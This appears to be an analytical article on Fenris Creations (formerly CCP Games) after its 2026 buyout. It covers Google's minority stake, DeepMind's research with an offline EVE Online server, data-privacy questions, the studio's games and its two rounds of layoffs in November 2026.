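Separate contracts cover Google's shares and DeepMind's research. Ashurst assigned the investment to a team that specialises in buying and investing in technology companies, and the research partnership to a team that handles digital business. In principle, Google could sell its shares while DeepMind continued its experiments, or keep its shares if DeepMind lost interest in EVE.

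The contracts are still closely related. Fenris announced them together, the same corporate group is involved in both, and each may contain terms that refer to the other. For example, DeepMind might lose its access to the game if a competitor bought the studio. The terms that would matter most are undisclosed: whether DeepMind pays a fee, whether other AI companies may use EVE, how long the agreement lasts and who owns what the researchers build.

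The idea predates Pearl Abyss's purchase of CCP. Pétursson told PocketGamer.biz that he had talked about an "AlphaEve" with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, at the start of 2017, long before such a project was feasible. The name follows AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In the buyout announcement, Hassabis said he had known Pétursson for many years.

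This history makes it less likely that the research is a cover for a financial rescue, or that DeepMind invented an interest in EVE because a cheap studio came up for sale. It doesn't explain why Google also wanted shares, since DeepMind could have licensed a copy of the game without them. A stake gives Google a claim on any profit the research brings to the studio, and perhaps some protection against losing access if the owner changes again. Fenris received Google's money when its managers had to pay for the company.

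### What DeepMind wants to learn from EVE

DeepMind works with an offline version of EVE Online that runs on a local server. Fenris Creations lists the research areas as long-horizon planning, memory and continual learning.

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for a result that comes much later. A player who wants a large warship may have to gather ore, build an industry, find allies and secure a transport route first. If the plan fails after several weeks, the cause may be a bad decision on the second day. An AI agent, a program that acts on its own towards a goal, has to work out which of its thousands of earlier actions was the mistake.

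Memory is the ability to store information and retrieve it when it becomes useful. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text or images at once, called its context window, and it loses anything older unless another system stores it. An agent in EVE might need to remember that an alliance broke a treaty three months ago.

Continual learning means picking up new skills after the original training while keeping the old ones. Neural networks tend to overwrite earlier learning when they train on something new. EVE's rules also change. When the Catalyst expansion altered mining and exploration in November 2025, an agent trained on the old rules would have had to adjust without forgetting how to trade or fight.

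DeepMind's existing game-playing agents fall well short of this. *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026) discusses SIMA 2, an agent that plays in three-dimensional virtual worlds. DeepMind says SIMA 2 has a fairly short memory of its interactions because it uses a small context window to respond quickly. Giving the agent more to remember increases the computation needed for each move, and in a fast game a slow response can be as bad as a wrong one. A slower agent would be better suited to trading in EVE, where a player can take a minute to think, than to piloting a ship under fire.

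An offline server lets researchers start two models from the same position, compare them, and repeat a test as often as they like. An agent that misbehaves there can't harm the live game's market or its players' fleets.

The offline copy, however, lacks the most unusual thing about EVE, its players. To explain the game's scientific value, Pétursson cites two decades of documented human behaviour and roughly 5,200 papers on Google Scholar that mention the game. A copy without players has no wars, shortages or betrayals unless the researchers create them. They could fill it with other AI agents, but then they would be studying a society of machines. They could also load a snapshot of the live game from a given date, including its markets and territories, which would give the agents a realistic starting point, but nobody in it would react like a human player.

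Fenris advertises EVE as a place where mistakes last, but on the offline server they last only as long as an experiment runs, because researchers can restart the world.

### From Fanfest to EVE Frontier

Pétursson and Adrian Bolton of DeepMind appeared together in May at EVE Fanfest, the studio's annual player gathering in Reykjavík. *Artificial intelligence, virtual worlds and human society* (2026), from the office of the President of Iceland, describes a discussion of AI's opportunities and dangers and its use for creativity and wellbeing. The president also spoke, calling virtual worlds an ideal setting for exploring how to develop AI for good. Her office does not mention a demonstration of an agent playing EVE.

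In *From Atari to EVE Online*, written in August, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) place the partnership in a line of DeepMind research that runs from Atari games through Go to the strategy game StarCraft. They also write of working with game developers to prototype new kinds of gameplay, so DeepMind's interest in EVE is partly commercial and Fenris is not its only partner. Scarr, writing about the same work in September, describes the researchers' hopes, including agents that deal with one another, but reports no results. By early December, no "AlphaEve" with measured successes had appeared in public.

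Fenris has also started a larger project of its own, which involves research inside EVE Frontier, its unfinished blockchain game. On 7 August it announced that it had hired Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir, a former Icelandic minister of justice and later of higher education, science and innovation, as senior director of AI partnerships. She will look for AI laboratories, universities and policymakers to take part in the research. She works from London (Sæberg, 2026, *Áslaug Arna í gervigreindina hjá Fenris Creations*).

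Unlike DeepMind's experiments, the Frontier project puts AI agents into a live world with real players. Researchers would watch how the agents set goals, respond to change and make decisions over long periods. Fenris says the work could contribute to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. It also hopes to improve the game through more convincing computer-controlled characters, better guidance for new players and faster testing.

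Teams from Fenris and DeepMind had held a two-day workshop that week, and PocketGamer.biz's *Former Icelandic minister joins Fenris Creations to lead AI partnerships* describes the DeepMind partnership as part of the foundation for the Frontier research. But Fenris is also looking for other laboratories, which suggests that its agreement with DeepMind isn't exclusive, at least for Frontier. This is some of the better evidence that Google doesn't control the studio's AI work, though it would be stronger if Fenris had named a second laboratory.

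Live research also carries risks that the offline server avoids. Pétursson told PocketGamer.biz that it was better to confine agents to "arguably human environments" than to let them "run loose in reality", but EVE Frontier is less separate from reality than most games. He wants its players to be able to trade the game's currency openly for real money, whereas EVE Online will remain a closed economy. Once that trade begins, an agent that outwits a player in a deal could cost the player real money.

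Players would then have good reason to ask whether they can tell agents from people, and whether they can refuse to deal with agents. In August, Fenris said only that it would share more details with players in due course. The project also depends on EVE Frontier, whose shrinking team lost the first nine posts that Fenris cut in November.

### What happens to players' data

Many players' first worry about the partnership was probably that Google would train its AI on them, and press coverage gave them some reason to think so. PocketGamer.biz, for example, described the project as DeepMind "training AI inside an offline Eve, drawn to 23 years of documented human behaviour", which a reader could take to mean that DeepMind has 23 years of players' records.

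Fenris Creations says more narrowly that DeepMind will use the offline version to "test and evaluate models in a controlled setting". Researchers test a model by letting it play and measuring how well it does, and train it by using examples or results to change the model itself. The announcement doesn't mention training, but research on continual learning almost has to involve it, because the agents have to learn.

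Training an agent in EVE doesn't require data about real players, because the agent can learn from its own attempts by repeating what works. But DeepMind has used human records before. AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, first learned to imitate anonymised recordings of human matches, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Imitation saves a great deal of trial and error in a complicated game, and EVE is more complicated than StarCraft, so DeepMind's researchers would have an obvious use for similar records from EVE.

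The records could include both data that outsiders can already get and data that only the studio has. Players have long built tools on ESI, an interface that lets other programs read game data such as market prices. Google needs neither a stake nor a partnership to use it. Only the studio has players' private messages, payment details and full activity logs.

Buying shares gave Google no right to any of these, and Fenris remains responsible for its customers' data. European data protection law applies in Iceland, so Fenris would need a legal basis for passing personal data to DeepMind and would have to tell players about it. Properly anonymised data falls outside these rules, but anonymising EVE's data takes more than removing names, since the leader of a famous alliance might be recognisable from the battles alone.

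The offline server addresses part of the worry by keeping DeepMind's agents away from live players, but it could still hold records of those players' past actions. The May announcement does not say whether it does. Fenris could settle the matter by disclosing what DeepMind received.

In EVE Frontier, researchers will have to observe real people, because the purpose is to see how agents behave among them. Anyone will be able to see some of what players do there, since public blockchains record transactions openly. The protections for the offline copy of EVE Online do not cover this second project, even though both involve DeepMind and began in the same year.

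### Google's position compared with Pearl Abyss's

Google has much less formal power over the studio than Pearl Abyss had.

| | Pearl Abyss, 2018 to May 2026 | Google, since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | All | A minority, size undisclosed |
| Board | Three of five members at the time of the sale | Any seat undisclosed |
| Selling the studio | Could decide alone | Can't force a sale by vote, but may have a veto or first refusal |
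| The studio's losses | Counted in full in its accounts | Can lose what it invested |
| Main interest | Revenue, later its own games | Return on its stake and DeepMind's research |

CCP's losses hurt Pearl Abyss's own results, which gave it a reason to sell. As a minority shareholder, Google wouldn't normally combine all of Fenris's results with its own, and Fenris is far too small to affect Google's results anyway. Google therefore has little reason to part with the studio over one bad quarter, or to rescue it.

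Pearl Abyss, a games company, could compare EVE with its own projects, and it eventually preferred those. Google uses the game for research, so it might object if the studio's managers wanted to simplify EVE Online or close an unprofitable part of it, because the game would then be less useful to its researchers. Google couldn't prevent such changes with a small stake alone, but Fenris might hesitate to disappoint an investor whose money it could need again.

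Technical dependence could develop more slowly. The two companies want to explore new gameplay based on DeepMind's technology, though such features are still only plans. If EVE came to rely on a DeepMind model for its computer-controlled characters, Fenris would have to accept Google's prices and changes or rebuild that part of the game. However, the studio released its Carbon engine and Trinity renderer as open-source software in July, according to PocketGamer.biz. The engine is only one part of EVE Online, but no investor or future owner can withdraw the released code or have exclusive use of it.

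### Did the stake free the studio or bind it?

The managers had to pay $100 million at closing for a company that was losing money, and no other buyer had publicly come forward. Any investor who accepted a minority stake therefore made it easier for them to buy the studio without giving it a new parent. Google's name may have helped as much as its cash, since Omega and Aldir could see that a company with expert knowledge of the technology also wanted to invest. The stake increased the studio's freedom if the alternative was more years under Pearl Abyss or a private equity owner who would have closed Vanguard and Frontier.

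This argument is plausible, but it holds only if the buyout needed Google's money. If Google put in $5 million, the others could probably have found that sum elsewhere, but probably not if it put in $40 million. The same uncertainty weakens the opposite argument, that the studio has exchanged a Korean owner for an American one. Google's influence would come close to Pearl Abyss's only if it held strong contractual rights or supplied money that Fenris can't replace.

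The studio's conduct since May suggests that Google is not covering its losses. The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026) contrasts November's job cuts with the assurance in May that the change of owners involved no layoffs. The second round removed 25 posts in Reykjavík, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026), and managers said they wanted to put operations on a solid footing for the next year. A studio with a rich owner would have had less need for these cuts. Fenris seems to depend on its own income and, if that falls short, on raising more money from investors.

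Google's influence could grow quickly at that point. Suppose Google owns 10% of Fenris and the studio needs another $20 million before its new games earn anything. If investors value the company at only $60 million before the investment, the $20 million buys a quarter of it. If Google provides all of the money, its original stake falls to 7.5%, but its total stake rises to 32.5%. That is just below the third of the votes that would let it block changes to the company's rules without a special contract. The managers could avoid this by finding another investor, keeping the studio's spending within what EVE Online earns, or releasing a game that sells well.

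## The new name and the first seven months

CCP Games became Fenris Creations on 6 May 2026, 23 years to the day after the release of EVE Online. "Fenris" is another name for Fenrir, a giant wolf in Norse mythology. The gods fear his strength and trick him into wearing an unbreakable magic ribbon, but at the end of the world he gets loose and kills Odin, the chief god. The story would suit a company escaping its owner, though the company may not have intended the comparison, since it thanked Pearl Abyss warmly when it announced the name. The name also recalls the studio's original name, Loki Multimedia, because Loki is Fenrir's father.

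Fenris Creations gave no reason in its press release for dropping the old name. One advantage is that the studio no longer shares its initials with the Chinese Communist Party, which was awkward for a company with an office in Shanghai and a Chinese edition of its main game. The new initials have a friendlier meaning for EVE Online players, who use "FC" for fleet commander, the person who directs the others in battle.

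The legal names changed too, from CCP ehf. to Fenris Creations ehf. in Reykjavík and from CCP Games UK Ltd to Fenris Creations UK Ltd. EVE Online kept its name. Fenris, which had its own board again, described its independence as a change "in ownership and governance only" and said that its leaders, studios, games and development plans would stay the same.

### Work on the three games

In July, Fenris released its Carbon engine as open source, together with Trinity, the part that draws the images. A game engine is the software that handles tasks such as graphics and communication with the server. Anyone can read, change and reuse open-source code for free under the terms of its licence. Outside programmers may find faults in Carbon or improve it at no cost to Fenris, but the release brings in no sales by itself. EVE Online and EVE Frontier both run on Carbon, while EVE Vanguard uses Epic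 Games' Unreal Engine, so the studio has to employ specialists in both.

EVE Online received two expansions in 2026, as Pearl Abyss's executives had said in February that it would. The first, Cradle of War, made it harder for alliances to rush fleets across the galaxy. An alliance that can reach any battle within minutes can defend a huge area with one fleet. If it needs much longer, smaller groups have a better chance of taking territory while the fleet is elsewhere. The second expansion, Fractured Skies, came out on 10 November.

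Conquests are planned next, for February 2027. According to The Escapist, they will add seasons to Factional Warfare, the part of the game in which players fight for one of its computer-run empires. Each season will have shared objectives, personal rewards and a definite winner in every war zone. The game itself will still have no final victory, and the rest of the galaxy will not change.

Vanguard had an alpha test, an early trial of an unfinished game, in July (2game.info, *EVE OnlineのFenris Creationsが人員削減 ロンドンでも削減を提案*, 2026). On 10 November, Fenris opened a paid alpha that runs around the clock, so the game now brings in at least some money. Players salvage parts from wrecked ships and can sell them in EVE Online's world. In the second quarter of 2027, they should also be able to help an empire win its Conquest. Vanguard is due on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, in the third quarter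 as an Early Access title, which customers buy before it is finished.

EVE Frontier has moved from technology built on Ethereum to the Sui blockchain. Sui stores each item as a separate object with its own owner and can process transactions on unrelated objects at the same time, which suits a game in which many players trade ships and cargo at once. Fenris plans an open beta, a late test that anyone can join, followed by a full launch. The launch will start repayments on the studio's $15 million advance, so Frontier will have to earn money fairly quickly.

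The two new games are behind the schedule CCP's directors gave in April 2026, though Fenris says its 2027 plans for all three games "remain on track". In April, the directors still expected the key release phases of both new games to begin in the middle of the year. Vanguard's paid alpha might count as such a phase, but it came in November, and Early Access on Steam is due more than a year after the April statement.

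### The nine posts on EVE Frontier

The first job cuts became public on 4 November, when several employees wrote on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs. Kerr (2026) reported the posts in *EVE Online developer Fenris Creations is cutting jobs after going independent* for the games industry site Vertical Slice. One former employee indicated that the layoffs were unexpected and attributed them to changes in the project.

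Eyrún Jónsdóttir, the studio's managing director of games publishing, then told the Icelandic news site Vísir that Fenris had cut nine full-time posts after reviewing how it organised Frontier's development. She said the decision would not affect the studio's other games or operations. The Nosy Gamer's *Nine Employees Laid Off The EVE Frontier Development Team* (2026) gives the Vísir report in translation.

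Fenris told Vertical Slice that Frontier's own leaders had proposed the changes because they wanted "a more focused development structure". It called the cuts "specific to EVE Frontier, rather than part of a broader company-wide restructuring". The Nosy Gamer suspects that Fenris wants to spend as little as possible on running Frontier after its commercial release and has now started to cut development spending too. This guess is plausible because the backers' money for the game had come in years earlier, and the studio would have to pay for any further work from its own income.

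### The cuts of 30 November

Less than four weeks later, Fenris announced it was reducing its team in Reykjavík and proposing cuts in London. In *Eve Online developer Fenris is cutting jobs across Reykjavík and London*, Kerr (2026) contrasted this with the assurance of early November and concluded that the situation appeared to have changed.

Fenris gave no numbers in its public statement, so most of the games press reported that the scale was unknown. But Eyrún gave Icelandic reporters a figure for Reykjavík the same day. RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, reported 25 jobs there, in addition to the nine on Frontier.

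Eyrún said the cuts were spread across the company's fields and games. Peter Farrell, a community manager at Fenris, wrote on Reddit that they mainly affected Frontier and Vanguard and that EVE Online's team was "minimally affected" (Kaser, 2026, *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season*). The two accounts are compatible, since The Escapist reports that Fenris also cut jobs in departments that serve all three games. Those cuts reduce the work done for EVE Online even if nobody on its own team has to leave.

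Such assurances call for some caution. When CCP gave up virtual reality in 2017, it said that the cuts would not affect EVE Online and would even strengthen it. Mein-MMO's *CCP hat fast das ganze Community-Team von EVE Online entlassen* then reported that the company had dismissed almost all of the game's community team. Farrell is more cautious, admitting that EVE Online lost something.

The Shanghai studio is not affected, according to Cutscene's *Le studio d'EVE Online réduit ses équipes à Reykjavik* (2026), which cites GamesIndustry.biz.

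### Whether the London cuts are final

In the English translation of RÚV's report published by The Nosy Gamer, Eyrún says Fenris is planning changes in Britain in consultation with staff, "but that final decisions have been made there". Fenris said the opposite in a statement the same day: "no final decisions have been made".

The company's version is almost certainly right, and the translation has probably lost a "not". Without it, the word "but" makes little sense, and there would be little point in consulting staff about a decision that was already final. British law also supports this reading, because an employer has to consult employees before making them redundant. If it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days, it must also consult their representatives and wait at least 30 days before the first dismissal. An employer that announced a final decision on the first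 day would risk legal claims.

Fenris has not published the number of jobs at risk in London, so it isn't clear whether the 30-day rule applies. If it does, and the consultation began on 30 November, no layoffs there could take effect before the end of December. The London studio develops Vanguard, whose paid alpha opened 20 days before the announcement.

### How large the cuts are

The Icelandic company had 165 employees at the end of 2025, and the British one averaged 87 that year, according to company filings that The Nosy Gamer looked up. The whole group averaged 385, which leaves roughly 130 people in Shanghai and elsewhere.

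Fenris did not disclose where the nine people on Frontier worked. Many of them may have worked in Reykjavík, since the studio has its headquarters there and gave the number to an Icelandic news site. One of the people Kerr quoted wrote of being "affected by redundancy", the usual British term, but this is very weak evidence that the person worked in Britain, as plenty of people in Iceland write British English. The share of Icelandic jobs that Fenris has cut can therefore only be given as a range.

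| Cuts counted | Posts | Staff in 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reykjavík cuts of 30 November only | 25 | 165 in Iceland | 15% |
| Both rounds, if all nine Frontier posts were in Iceland | 34 | 165 in Iceland | 21% |
| Both rounds, whole group | 34 | 385 on average | 9% |

Posts in London would add to the last figure, with every ten equal to about 11% of the British staff and 2.6% of the group's. All of these percentages are approximate because the staff numbers are from 2025, and people may have joined or left before November. Fenris has not published the size of the Frontier team, so the share of the team that the first nine posts represented is unknown.

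### What Fenris said about layoffs in May

Fenris wrote in the May press release that "this transition does not involve restructuring or layoffs". The Escapist treats this as a promise and writes that it "lasted about six months". Cutscene describes it more mildly, as an assurance that the studio had no restructuring or layoffs planned.

Read literally, the sentence describes the deal. Its subject is the transition, it is in the present tense, and Fenris did not say how long jobs would be safe. A change of owner often leads to immediate layoffs, particularly if the buyer already has its own accountants, marketers and testers. Fenris was saying that this would not happen, and apparently it did not, as the first known cuts came six months later.

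But Fenris addressed the passage to employees and the local community in Iceland, who wanted to know whether their jobs were safe, not how to classify the transaction. In the next sentence, Fenris ruled out any "planned changes to the company's organizational structure", and it added that all three studios would keep operating as they were. In the same release it called itself profitable, and the chairman, Birgir Már Ragnarsson, spoke of starting "from a position of strength". An employee reading this could reasonably have expected to keep their job for more than six months.

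Fenris responded to the criticism in early November by saying the May statement "reflected our plans at that point". That is a fair defence if true, because plans can change. In making it, Fenris also conceded that the statement was partly about the future, since a description of the deal alone would not have needed that explanation.

So the May statement was a reassurance about current plans, and calling it a broken promise goes too far. Whether it was candid depends on what the managers already expected. They knew how much CCP had been losing and that no parent company would cover the next loss, so they must have considered that they might have to cut costs. They may also have hoped that new games or new investors would bring in money first. In August they were still hiring, for the new post of senior director of AI partnerships. Neither the losses nor the hiring proves what they had planned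 in May.

Fenris's assurance in early November that the cuts were not part of a company-wide restructuring is harder to defend, because within four weeks it announced cuts across several departments in two countries. Choosing 25 posts and preparing a consultation abroad usually takes some weeks, so some managers were probably working on the second round, or knew it was likely, while Fenris was describing the first as a matter for one team. It's also possible that the bad news arrived in mid-November and the studio acted very fast.

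### The reasons for the cuts

Fenris said of the second round that "the games industry is moving faster than ever, and business conditions have shifted". It wanted to put itself "on a sustainable footing". Eyrún gave the Icelandic press similar reasons, citing fluctuations in the industry and the need for solid operations in the coming year.

The company did not say which conditions had shifted. Its revenue may have fallen, investors may have become less willing to invest, or costs may have risen. Until the buyout, outsiders could check EVE Online's sales in Pearl Abyss's quarterly results. Fenris's accounts for 2026 will probably not appear before the spring of 2027, judging by when CCP's directors signed the last ones.

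CCP's heavy losses before the sale are enough to explain the cuts, though. Business conditions may well have worsened since May, but the studio's finances were already unsustainable when it became independent.

The savings are small compared with that loss. The group's average salary was $107,000 in 2025, so 34 posts cost about $3.6 million a year. The saving may be somewhat larger, because salaries in Reykjavík are probably above the average and employers also pay pension contributions and payroll tax. It will also be delayed, because employees who are laid off are usually paid for a notice period. At the pace of early 2026, the operating loss would be about $33 million a year, and the known cuts would reduce it by roughly a ninth.

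To close the gap through salaries alone, Fenris would have had to dismiss about 300 of its 385 people, leaving too few to run EVE Online, let alone finish two more games. The studio must therefore also be counting on something else, such as lower marketing costs, higher sales or new investment. It may have made further savings since May without announcing them. If not, more cuts are likely unless the new games start to earn money soon. The Nosy Gamer took the November round to be the last in Iceland, but Fenris did not promise that.

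### A return to old habits?

The blogger Arcturus saw the November cuts as a return to the studio's old cycle of new ideas and layoffs. He also complained that Fenris had announced them only on X and not alongside its press releases, but the statement was also on LinkedIn, where Kerr found it the same day. Arcturus does not expect the studio to go bankrupt, because EVE Online "still makes plenty of money".

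CCP's history gives his view some support. In 2011, after a revolt by EVE Online's players, CCP moved work from World of Darkness back to the EVE universe and cut 20% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Atlanta, according to Cutscene. CCP cut 56 jobs when it cancelled World of Darkness in 2014 and dismissed another 49 people from its publishing division less than two months later, PC Gamer's *EVE Online studio CCP Games lays off 49 employees* reported. These layoffs and the 2017 retreat from virtual reality all came before Pearl Abyss bought the company, and each followed a costly attempt to make something other than EVE Online.

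The cuts of 2026 are so far smaller than those of 2014 and 2017. CCP ended its failed projects in those years, but this time Fenris has kept both new games, Vanguard and Frontier, with fewer people working on them. Both may still succeed. They also date from the Pearl Abyss years, so the studio had kept betting on new games before it regained its independence.

Fenris also has reasons besides optimism to keep both games. Cancelling Frontier could lead to a dispute with the backers who paid for its tokens, and Vanguard already has paying customers. Giving up either game would also end any chance of recovering what the studio has spent on it, when release is close.

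Smaller teams may work more slowly. At the rate CCP was losing money before the sale, reaching profitability about six weeks later would cost as much as cutting the 34 posts saves in a year.
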